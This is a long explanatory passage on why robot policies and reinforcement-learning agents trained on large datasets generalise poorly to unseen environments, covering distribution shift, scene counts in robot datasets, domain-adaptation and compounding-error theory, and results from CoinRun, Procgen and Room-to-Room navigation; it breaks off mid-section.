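# Why embodied agents trained on large datasets generalise poorly to unseen environments, and what data augmentation and other remedies fix

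## What counts as an unseen environment

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated body, that perceives its surroundings and acts in them, so its actions change what it perceives next. Such agents often do well where they were trained and much worse elsewhere. Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a mug on a shelf in one kitchen and must now do it in another. The counter is a different colour, the shelf is ten centimetres higher, the camera is on the other side of the sink, and the mug has a thicker handle. The arm may cope with some of these differences and fail on others.

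The arm's policy is the learned function that turns observations (camera images, often joint angles too) and usually an instruction into actions. The two main ways to train a policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, people record demonstrations, typically by steering the arm by remote control, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until its outputs match the recorded actions as closely as possible. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out actions, usually in simulation, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward, for example one point whenever the mug ends up on the shelf.

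Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines a VLA as a system that needs both images and a natural-language instruction as input and directly generates control commands. Builders usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and train it further on robot demonstrations. An episode, also called a trajectory or demonstration, is one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish.

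### What can change

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and sort every change to it by its effects. A change is visual if the robot's first image differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. One change can be several of these at once. Here is roughly how that works out for the mug:

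| What changes | Example | Different image? | Different correct action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | new lighting, counter colour, stray objects out of the way | yes | no |
| Camera position | camera on the other side of the sink | yes | no, but see below |
| Layout | higher shelf, clutter in the arm's path | yes | yes |
| Object position | mug further to the right | yes | yes |
| Object, colour only | red mug instead of blue | yes | no |
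| Object, size or shape | thicker handle | yes | yes |
| Robot's starting pose | arm begins folded to one side | yes | yes |
| Physical dynamics | heavier mug, slippery shelf | no | yes |
| Instruction, reworded | "place" instead of "put" | no | no |
| Instruction, new goal | "put the mug in the sink" | no | yes |

A task-relevant factor is a feature of the scene or instruction that determines the right action, such as the position of the mug. Wall colour is a task-irrelevant factor, since an expert would act the same way whatever the colour.

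The last column matters a great deal for judging remedies. When only the image changes, the training data may already contain the motion the robot needs, and the policy has to produce it despite the new look. If the correct action changes, a policy that reproduces the old motion perfectly will still miss the mug, even if it has been trained to ignore wall colour.

Camera changes are hard to classify. Gao and colleagues treat a new viewpoint as a purely visual change, because the arm's correct path through the room stays the same. But the policy receives pixels, and moving the camera changes how those pixels relate to motion. A mug in the middle of the picture might call for a 40-centimetre forward reach with the camera in its old place, and a different reach once the camera has moved. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), a paper on how VLAs represent motion, groups camera changes with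 changes of starting pose because both alter the geometry that links what the robot sees to what it should do, which new lighting or a new background does not.

Physical dynamics raise the opposite problem, because they can differ between scenes that look the same. A full mug and an empty one can look identical from the camera's angle, so the first image doesn't show whether the mug needs a firmer grip, and the policy can detect the difference only once the robot lifts it.

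*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different list, varying seven things in a simulator: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's initial pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures, and sensor noise such as blur. Such lists treat changes one at a time, which helps with diagnosis, but a move to a new kitchen changes most of these things at once.

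An environment can also be unseen because it combines familiar elements in a new way. Suppose that in all the demonstrations, red mugs stood on the left of the counter and blue mugs on the right. A red mug on the right is then a new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar position. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this combinatorial interpolation. They distinguish it from ordinary interpolation, where test conditions stay within the training range, and from extrapolation, where they go beyond it (for instance, a shelf higher than any in the demonstrations).

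### Distribution shift and the generalisation gap

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. More exactly, the two sets of situations come from different probability distributions. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe several forms, two of which matter here. Write x for the input and y for the right output:

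- In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The inputs look different, but the right response to any given input is what it always was.
- In a concept shift, the relation between x and y itself changes, for instance because something important that the model cannot observe has changed.

Repainting a kitchen causes a covariate shift. So does moving a mug, even though the correct action changes, because the image shows the mug's new position. Swapping the mug for one that looks the same but weighs twice as much causes a concept shift, at least for a policy that relies only on a camera. Some covariate shifts require the robot to move differently and others don't, so it's worth asking separately whether a new environment does.

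A test situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training data does not cover it. Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term, and that authors often leave their own definitions implicit. They also note that a model can fail without any distribution shift, on inputs that were always possible but too rare for a finite dataset to represent well. A single failure in a new kitchen is therefore weak evidence that distribution shift caused it.

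To measure generalisation, researchers use a seen/unseen split, training only on some conditions and testing on the others. The test is zero-shot if the robot gets no training data from the test setting. The unseen conditions vary widely and need not include a new room. In one generalisation test, *MESA* (2026), a simulated evaluation framework for robot manipulation, divides the part of the table that the arm can reliably reach into two regions, trains with objects in the first, and tests with objects in the second. In another, it trains on some digital models of each object and tests on others, so that the arm meets, for example, a wine bottle it has never handled.

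Unseen environments also differ in whether they come from the same distribution as the training environments. If an agent trains on 80 houses chosen at random from 100, the other 20 are new houses from the same distribution. If it trains in simulated houses and is tested in a real one, the distribution is different. Kirk and colleagues distinguish these two settings, and a robot that passes the first kind of test can fail the second.

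The generalisation gap is performance in the training environments minus performance in unseen ones. Kirk and colleagues write it for reinforcement learning as

gap(π) = R(π, training environments) − R(π, test environments)

where π is the policy and R its expected total reward. For robots the usual stand-in for R is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. Suppose the arm shelves the mug in 18 of 20 trials in the old kitchen and 9 of 20 in the new one. Its success rates are 90% and 45%, and the gap is 45 percentage points. With so few trials this is a rough figure (the standard error is about 13 points).

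A policy can have a small gap and still perform poorly. A second policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials in the old kitchen and 8 of 20 in the new one has a gap of only 10 points, but it does worse than the first policy in both kitchens. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero. The test setting may also be easier than the training setting, which shrinks the gap regardless of what the policy has learned. Kirk and colleagues recommend looking at performance in the unseen setting first and using the gap as a supplement.

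### "Unseen" is a matter of degree

None of these definitions settles how different a new environment has to be. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, complain that the label "unseen" is vague for exactly this reason: a kitchen with a different layout asks much more of a robot than the old kitchen with a new countertop colour. They propose to define the difficulty relative to a particular set of demonstrations:

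- The test is in-distribution if at least one demonstration both starts from a matching view and contains the right sequence of actions.
- It calls for visual generalisation if no demonstration matches on both counts, but at least one contains the right actions.
- It calls for behavioural generalisation if no demonstration contains the right actions.

On this account, whether a kitchen counts as unseen depends on the training data. The same mug on the same shelf can be in-distribution for one dataset and a behavioural challenge for another. Even for one robot, the answer can depend on whether you compare the test with all its pretraining data or only with the smaller set its builders used at the end. Companies increasingly train on large private datasets, so outsiders often can't make the comparison. Researchers can also mislabel tests. Gao and colleagues sometimes found people in the background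 of benchmark scenes that earlier researchers had labelled in-distribution, which makes the test a visual one under Gao and colleagues' definitions.

The same issue arose earlier in navigation research. *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment* (2018) introduced a large collection of simulated houses. It distinguished low-level variation (colours, textures, objects) from high-level variation (the layout of the house) and argued that an agent needs to be robust to both.

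A new flat can therefore be a fairly easy test. If it has the same flat-pack shelf at the same height as the training flats, the arm may need no new motions. Moving the camera in a familiar kitchen can be harder. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (Jiang, Ji et al., 2025) gives one reason. A policy that isn't explicitly given the camera's position often infers it from the fixed background, such as where the table's edge appears in the image. If the camera or the workspace shifts, that inference goes wrong and the arm reaches for the wrong place, even in a familiar room.

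### Why a million episodes can cover few environments

The number of kitchens in a robot dataset is a better guide than the number of episodes to how well an agent trained on it will generalise to new kitchens. Large datasets are advertised by their number of episodes, and the number of kitchens is usually tiny by comparison.

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 76,000 robot episodes, totalling 350 hours at 15 steps a second. An average episode therefore lasts about 17 seconds, or roughly 250 steps, and the counter, walls and light stay the same in nearly all of those steps. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measures the visual diversity of robot datasets using only the first image of each episode, because later frames usually differ so little from it.

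Consecutive training episodes are most likely recorded at the same table, because a robot arm is heavy and moving it raises safety and logistical problems. Researchers also can't scrape recorded robot actions from the web the way they scrape photographs. Xing and colleagues add that laboratories find it hard to vary scenes and viewpoints between episodes and tend to fix the list of skills in advance. A thousand episodes from such a setup contain plenty of information about reaching and grasping, but only one example of what a room looks like.

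The best-known attempt to get around this is to pool existing datasets. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million real-robot episodes, covering 22 kinds of robot. They acknowledge that individual robot datasets are often narrow, with one environment, one set of objects or a small range of tasks, and they hope the combined collection covers more.

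Khazatsky and colleagues counted episodes and scenes for several datasets, including this one. They count a scene as new if the robot's workspace changes substantially, such as when someone wheels the robot to another corner of the kitchen. Rearranging objects or changing the tablecloth doesn't count. The last column below is one count divided by the other.

| Dataset | Episodes | Scenes | Episodes per scene |
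|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Opt | 800,000 | 1 | 800,000 |
| RT-1 | 130,000 | 2 | 65,000 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 1,400,000 | 311 | about 4,500 |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,100 | 24 | about 2,500 |
| DROID | 76,000 | 564 | about 135 |

DROID has about a twentieth as many episodes as Open X-Embodiment but nearly twice as many scenes, because its collectors typically moved to a new scene after about 20 minutes of recording. But its 564 scenes are in 52 buildings, so many of them presumably share floors, furniture and daylight. The pooled data in Open X-Embodiment is also uneven in ways the averages don't show. The Franka arm accounts for the most distinct scenes, while the xArm and the Google Robot contribute the most episodes through a few large datasets.

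Newer collections have the same problem. *WALL-SS* (2026), a paper on video-predicting models for robots, values AgiBotWorld-Beta for its variety, since the 1,003,672 episodes cover more than 100 robots in more than 100 real-world scenarios. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on the same kind of model, cites the AgiBot data as a prominent example of narrowness because most of its clips show almost the same environments or tasks. Both descriptions can be right, because a hundred scenarios is a lot for robotics but still leaves an average of up to 10,000 episodes for each.

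Creating a new scene takes far less work in simulation, but a benchmark can still be narrow if everyone tests on its standard scenes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another. It has 130 manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Other researchers now commonly use it to evaluate VLAs.

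Having few environments also makes coincidences likely. If the only kitchen with white tiles has its shelf on the left, the rule "reach left when the tiles are white" fits the data perfectly. Such a rule is called a shortcut. It relies on a factor that is irrelevant to the task, and it works in training because that factor happens to go with the right action. Data augmentation makes extra training examples by altering existing ones, for example by cropping or recolouring the images or replacing their backgrounds. This is an easy way to break up such coincidences without taking the robot to another kitchen.

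## What theory predicts when training and test environments differ

No known theorem predicts how often a robot trained in one set of kitchens will succeed in another. Four theoretical results each explain part of the drop in performance, under assumptions that real robots only partly meet.

### Environments as contexts

Theory usually starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of sets of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. Kirk and colleagues use an extended version, the contextual MDP, to describe a collection of environments. Each episode has a context c, which represents everything that stays fixed during the episode, such as wall colour, shelf height or the weight of the mug. The context can affect how the episode starts, how objects move, what the camera shows and what earns reward. The agent may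 or may not be able to observe the context.

Contexts come from a distribution p(c), and the expected return of a policy π is an average over them:

R(π) = E over c ~ p(c) of [return of π in the environment with context c]

The generalisation gap compares two such averages, so it can hide differences between individual kitchens. Suppose the mug-shelving arm succeeds in 95%, 90% and 85% of trials in three training kitchens, and in 70% and 20% of trials in two new ones. The averages are 90% and 45%, so the gap is 45 points, but the arm's success rate is 20 points below the training average in one new kitchen and 70 points below it in the other.

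Kirk and colleagues illustrate interpolation, combination and extrapolation with a simulator that has adjustable friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 requires interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 requires combining familiar values in a new way, which is hard here because the agent has never seen the two factors vary together and so has no evidence about their joint effect. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 requires extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to extrapolate correctly to unseen values. They also think that more training samples help only up to a point, because extra samples rarely add variety, whereas even a few additional contexts can improve performance.

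The contextual MDP describes the problem but yields no prediction by itself. Kirk and colleagues consider it almost certainly impossible to prove performance guarantees from the contextual MDP alone, since one can always construct contexts in which nothing learned in training carries over. For example, a test kitchen could swap the robot's "open gripper" and "close gripper" commands. A guarantee needs a further assumption about how the training and test contexts are related.

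### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out a guarantee that is informative when some single rule works well in both places. Their setting is much simpler than robot control. A classifier h gives each input one of two labels. For instance, it might look at a picture and decide whether the gripper should close now. It learns from a source domain S (the old kitchen) and must work in a target domain T (the new one). For every classifier h in the class H that the learner can choose from,

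ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the shares of pictures that h gets wrong in the new kitchen and the old one.
- d(S, T) is a divergence, a measure of how different the two sets of pictures are. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree in the old kitchen with how often they disagree in the new one. The divergence is twice the largest such difference that any pair produces.
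- λ is the error of the best shared rule. It's the lowest sum of old-kitchen and new-kitchen error that any single classifier in H can reach.

The proof compares h with the best shared rule. If h makes few errors in the old kitchen, it mostly agrees with that rule there. The rate of disagreement can change by at most ½ d between kitchens, so h must also mostly agree with the rule in the new kitchen. Since the rule is mostly right there, h is too. With a source error of 0.02, a divergence of 0.2 and a λ of 0.03, the error of h in the new kitchen is at most 0.15.

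When λ is large, training in the old kitchen can't be relied on to prepare the agent for the new one, however much training there is. A concept shift can make λ large. If identical-looking mugs are always full in the old kitchen and always empty in the new one, any rule for choosing a firm or a light grip from the picture will be wrong in one of the two kitchens.

The divergence is the main reason the bound is of little use for robots. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of divergence from unlabelled pictures by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. But a modern network can nearly always tell two kitchens apart. Such a network disagrees with the constant answer "old kitchen" on every picture of the new kitchen and on none of the old one. That makes d equal to 2, its maximum, so the bound on the error is at least 1, which no classifier's error can exceed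 anyway. This happens even if the kitchens differ only in wall colour and the robot's policy ignores walls, because the divergence depends on the worst pair of classifiers in H, not on the one the robot runs.

The version of the bound for finite data has a further term for sampling error:

4 √( (2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of unlabelled pictures from each domain, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. With one picture from each of DROID's 76,000 episodes, as many from the new domain, δ = 0.05 and a modest V of 1,000, the term comes to about 2.2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, which make the term even larger. The formula also holds only for independently drawn pictures, and pictures from the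 same few rooms aren't independent.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tested such bounds in practice. They list 25 published bounds, none of which was computed in full in its original paper. They computed four themselves, on handwritten digits and X-rays, under conditions chosen to be favourable. All four exceeded 1, which is too high to be informative. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the analysis, so the looseness is partly fixable, at least for small image-classification problems.

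More recent papers address other weaknesses in the theory. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that earlier measures of concept shift are ill-defined when some test inputs never occur in training, because the training distribution assigns no right answer to an input it can't produce. A camera in a new kitchen normally produces such inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) presents a bound that can be tighter than earlier ones and covers more kinds of task. VLAs are also pretrained, and *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) argues that existing domain adaptation theory can't analyse the error of pretrained models and that the field needs new tools. Other papers, including *ODD* (2025), do not use worst-case bounds and instead try to estimate a trained model's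 error in a new domain directly from unlabelled examples.

Even a tight bound of this kind would cover only single decisions on inputs that don't depend on earlier decisions. But a robot's success rate depends on hundreds of decisions in a row, each of which affects what the camera sees next.

### Compounding error

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed what happens when a learner's own actions determine its later inputs. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Along the demonstrator's own path, the policy chooses the wrong action in a share ε of the states. Then

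J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π* is the demonstrator's.

The T² comes from multiplying two factors of T. The probability of making any mistake during the task is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covers, such as one where the mug is tilted in its gripper. In the worst case it never recovers and receives the maximum penalty at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying this T by the probability Tε gives T²ε.

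With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the expected cost would be Tε = 0.1. For 250 steps, about the length of an average DROID episode, the figures are 62.5 and 0.25.

The bound is an upper limit, but there are examples in which mistakes do grow quadratically. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and receives its own previous output as input. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the formula for that example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, which is about half the bound but 47 times the number expected without compounding.

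Errors can compound even in the kitchen where people recorded the demonstrations, but a new kitchen makes matters worse by raising ε. If the policy errs in 0.5% of the states that a demonstrator would visit there, instead of 0.1%, the bound for a 100-step task rises from 10 to 50, out of a maximum cost of 100. A modest loss of accuracy on individual frames can therefore accompany a large drop in success rate.

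Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on everything, and repeat from step 2.

This gives the policy examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, where ε is now the best available policy's error on the states collected over all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the quadratic growth disappears. If the mistake can't be undone, as when the mug has broken, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that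 of ordinary imitation.

DAgger needs an expert who can keep labelling new states over many rounds, and its guarantee requires more rounds for longer tasks. The robot must also be able to fail safely while it practises. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in two video games, where crashes do no damage. The expert was a human in a racing game and a planning program in *Super Mario Bros.* DAgger also collects states only from the places where the robot practises, so running it in the old kitchen teaches the arm to recover from a bad grasp there but adds no pictures of the new kitchen.

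### How fast do errors compound?

The T² result has been challenged from two directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that imitation can do much better even without an expert to query during training. They train the policy with the log loss, which penalises the policy more when it gives the demonstrator's action less probability. They also assume that the class of policies includes the demonstrator's and that the same policy applies at every step. For a deterministic demonstrator and a fixed number of demonstrations, their bound on the imitator's shortfall grows only in proportion to T. They show that under these conditions, methods like DAgger can't in general improve on plain imitation. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot, with tasks of 50 to 500 steps, the shortfall didn't grow with task length once they had put rewards on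 a common scale.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion for robots. It argues that both the T² bound and the result of Foster and colleagues assume that the learner can match the demonstrator's action exactly. This is feasible when the action is a button press, but a robot arm moves by continuous amounts, and a policy that moves it 10.01 centimetres where the demonstrator moved it 10 has not matched the action. For continuous actions, the paper constructs problems in which the error during execution is at least on the order of 1.05^T times the error on the demonstrations, up to a cap. At T = 100, that factor is about 130.

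The physical systems in these problems are stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance die out, and they stay stable when the demonstrator is in control. But the learner faces two candidate systems, each with its own demonstrator, and has too few demonstrations to tell which system is real. Each demonstrator's policy would destabilise the other system. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well on the recorded data therefore amplifies small errors in one of the two, and the learner cannot determine which. The result holds for any method that learns from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth, deterministic policy. It does not hold if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path, in which case plain imitation works.

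Foster and colleagues' result for a walking robot is compatible with this construction, because errors can grow exponentially in some systems that look harmless without doing so in all of them. How quickly they compound on a particular robot arm has to be measured.

Most current robot policies use action chunking: they predict a short sequence of actions from one image and carry out several of them before taking a new image. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) is motivated by the result of Simchowitz and colleagues, and studies chunking and more exploratory demonstrations as ways around it. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why a robot does better with less frequent observations. When the arm has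 begun to drift, the current image is further from the demonstrations than an image from a few steps earlier, so the older image can be a better basis for choosing an action.

They tested this with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an old image. On 90 LIBERO tasks, policies that used only the current image succeeded in 68.9% of trials, chunked policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. When the commands are target positions for the arm, they derive an error on the order of T²ε for ordinary policies and T²ε/k for policies that act on images up to k steps old. In the example above, k = 10 reduces the error estimate from 10 to about 1, ignoring constant factors.

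Part of the gain from chunking is unrelated to drift. Human demonstrators pause, for instance after grasping a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has already waited. Delay also explains only part of the gain. On a difficult tool-hanging task, ordinary policies succeeded 28.0% of the time, delayed ones 51.6% and chunked ones 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to averaging, since a chunked policy in effect combines several predictors that use images of different ages. All of these trials used tasks from the training set, so they are evidence that chunking limits compounding errors, but they don't show how much it helps in a new room.

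### Not knowing which environment it is

Reinforcement learning avoids one cause of compounding error, because the agent practises from the states its own actions lead to. But it has a different problem when training environments are few. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so reading the map is the best strategy in training. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, peeking would have worked better, but training gave the robot no incentive to prefer it.

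The map does contain the answer, so in the formal sense the robot observes everything it needs. What it lacks is enough experience to know how maps in general correspond to enclosures. Ghosh and colleagues describe this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see the full state. Start with a prior probability for each MDP that might be the true one, and update on the training data D to get a posterior P(M | D). In the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge), each episode begins by drawing an MDP M from this posterior. The agent acts in M without being told which one it is. Ghosh and colleagues prove that

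J_POMDP(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

so a policy's expected return in this imaginary problem equals its expected return at test time, provided that the prior is right. Maximising return in training solves a different problem, and the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse at test than the best one available.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the difference with pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item and could keep guessing until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, which is optimal on pictures it has learned. When it misread a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Variants that switched to random guessing, or ruled out labels one by one, performed equally well in training and better on new pictures.

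Suppose the agent's evidence gives "shirt" a probability of 80% and "coat" 20%. An agent that always guesses "shirt" will never be right in a fifth of cases. An agent that remembers its guesses can try "shirt" and then "coat", making 0.2 wrong guesses on average. For an agent without memory, the best policy is to choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. It then guesses "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, making 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

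So to do well in an unseen environment, an agent generally needs to remember what has happened during the episode and change its behaviour accordingly. The best policy may include actions that are suboptimal in every environment the agent could be in, given what it has observed. For example, the mug-shelving arm might pause and look around the counter before reaching. This wastes time in any kitchen it already knows, so training for speed there would remove the pause. Adding the same amount of randomness to the policy in every situation is not a reliable substitute, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each one.

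Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for realistic environments, so Ghosh and colleagues used an approximation, which they call crude. They trained four policies on overlapping random subsets of a video game's training levels, penalised them for disagreeing, and combined them so that an action remains an option if any one of the four favours it. With 200 training levels, the combined policy beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. On a maze game with only 50 training levels, the standard algorithm's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy, while the combined policy's did not. The theory also does not specify the prior, on which everything the agent believes about a new kitchen depends.

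### Underdetermination

Suppose that in every demonstration a kettle stood directly below the shelf. The shortcut "put the mug 40 centimetres above the kettle" then fits the data as well as "put the mug on the shelf" does. Training data underdetermines the rule when several rules fit it equally well but differ elsewhere. If f(x) = g(x) for every input x that can occur in training, then f and g have the same loss on any training sample, whatever its size. They also score the same on held-out episodes from the same kitchens, so the usual check for overfitting won't show which one the policy has learned. A demonstration with the kettle on the other side of the room can separate the two rules.

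The other results have the same limit. In the domain adaptation bound, more pictures shrink the sampling term but don't change the divergence or λ. Simchowitz and colleagues derive exponential error from two systems that the demonstrations don't distinguish. In the epistemic POMDP, the posterior stays spread over several environments as long as the data is compatible with all of them.

Which rule the policy learns may depend on the network's architecture, its pretraining, its random initial weights, or whether one cue is easier to pick out of an image than another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification and treat it as a general problem for machine learning. None of the four results predicts which rule the policy will learn. Xing and colleagues go a little further in their account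 of shortcuts in robot data, using mutual information to measure how strongly irrelevant factors are associated with relevant ones.

In real datasets the coincidence is often imperfect, but training may still put little pressure on the policy to change. If the kettle is somewhere else in one demonstration out of a thousand, a policy that follows the kettle still fits 99.9% of the episodes. A larger share of examples in which the two rules call for different actions helps. People can record these examples by moving the kettle, or data augmentation can supply them, as long as the recorded action is still correct for the altered scene.

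## Simulated tests in buildings and game levels the agent has not seen

In a simulator, researchers can count the training environments, hold others back for testing, and vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of training the same. They can therefore measure how many environments an agent needs before it does as well in new ones as in the ones it trained on, which the theory does not specify.

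### Game levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a random seed. The character starts at the left end, the coin is at the right end, and touching an obstacle on the way is fatal. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent on an unlimited supply. Every agent played for 256 million time steps, so the agents had the same amount of experience and differed only in how varied it was. These are the results for the better of two network designs:

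| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The score on training levels hardly changes, so researchers cannot tell from it that the agent trained on 100 levels will fail a third of new ones.

The number of levels needed depends on the game and on how the agent is built and trained. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it and has to remember where it has been, 16,000 levels still left a gap of 12 points, which closed only at around 128,000 levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, larger networks, standard regularisation and extra randomness in the agent's actions all improved performance on new levels.

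In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games. In almost all of them, agents strongly overfitted to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on unseen ones. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think a varied set works as a curriculum, in which agents learn skills on some levels that help them on others.

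They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Each episode began at level one, and the agent moved to the next level whenever it finished one. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

These level counts can't be converted into numbers of kitchens, because the game agents had no pretraining and a level generator varies different things from an architect. Still, DROID has only 564 scenes, and the CoinRun agent trained on 500 levels had a 19-point gap between training levels and new ones. Even closing that gap wouldn't show that the agent had learned to seek the coin. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that ignores it and just runs right can also succeed on new levels. Later experiments found this failure.

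### Following directions through scanned houses

In vision-and-language navigation, an agent follows written directions through a building. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu et al., 2017) introduced the standard test, Room-to-Room (R2R). It uses Matterport3D, a set of panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, taken from viewpoints about 2.25 metres apart. The agent moves by choosing a neighbouring viewpoint. An instruction might direct it up the stairs, past the bathroom and to the side of the bed. Paths average 10 metres, and the agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal.

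Anderson and colleagues assigned 61 buildings to training. The "val-seen" set has new instructions in those buildings. The "val-unseen" set has 11 other buildings. The test set has 18 more, and its goal locations are stored only on the evaluation server.

Their own agent succeeded on 38.6% of validation instructions in buildings it had trained in (val-seen), 21.8% in new buildings (val-unseen) and 20.4% of test instructions. People succeeded 86.4% of the time in the test buildings. An agent that set off in a random direction scored about 16% on both validation sets, so training added about 23 points in familiar buildings and less than 6 in new ones.

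The agent had practised in the training buildings with an online version of DAgger. Compared with imitating shortest paths alone, this added 11.5 points in seen buildings but only 2.2 in unseen ones, so most of the gain was specific to the training buildings.

*Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020) collected the scores of later agents. Some of those scores are below.

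| Agent | Val-seen | Val-unseen | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First R2R agent | 38.6% | 21.8% | 16.8 |
| Speaker-Follower | 66.4% | 35.5% | 30.9 |
| RCM | 66.7% | 42.8% | 23.9 |
| Regretful | 69% | 50% | 19 |
| EnvDrop | 62.1% | 52.2% | 9.9 |

Another agent on their list had no gap at all, but it succeeded only 31% of the time in either set.

### Where the gap came from

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause, using a standard agent that scored 56.1% in seen buildings and 47.5% in unseen ones.

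They first checked whether unfamiliar wording in the instructions might explain why the agent did worse in unseen buildings. Validation instructions for seen and unseen buildings resembled the training instructions about as closely, and at the same degree of resemblance, the agent still did better in seen buildings.

Next they considered the network of viewpoints and connections, which an agent could memorise like a map. They trained the agent with its visual input replaced by zeros, leaving only the instruction and the available directions. It scored 38.5% in seen buildings and 41.0% in unseen ones, so the gap disappeared. Vision added 17.6 points in seen buildings but only 6.5 in unseen ones, so little of what the agent learned from images carried over.

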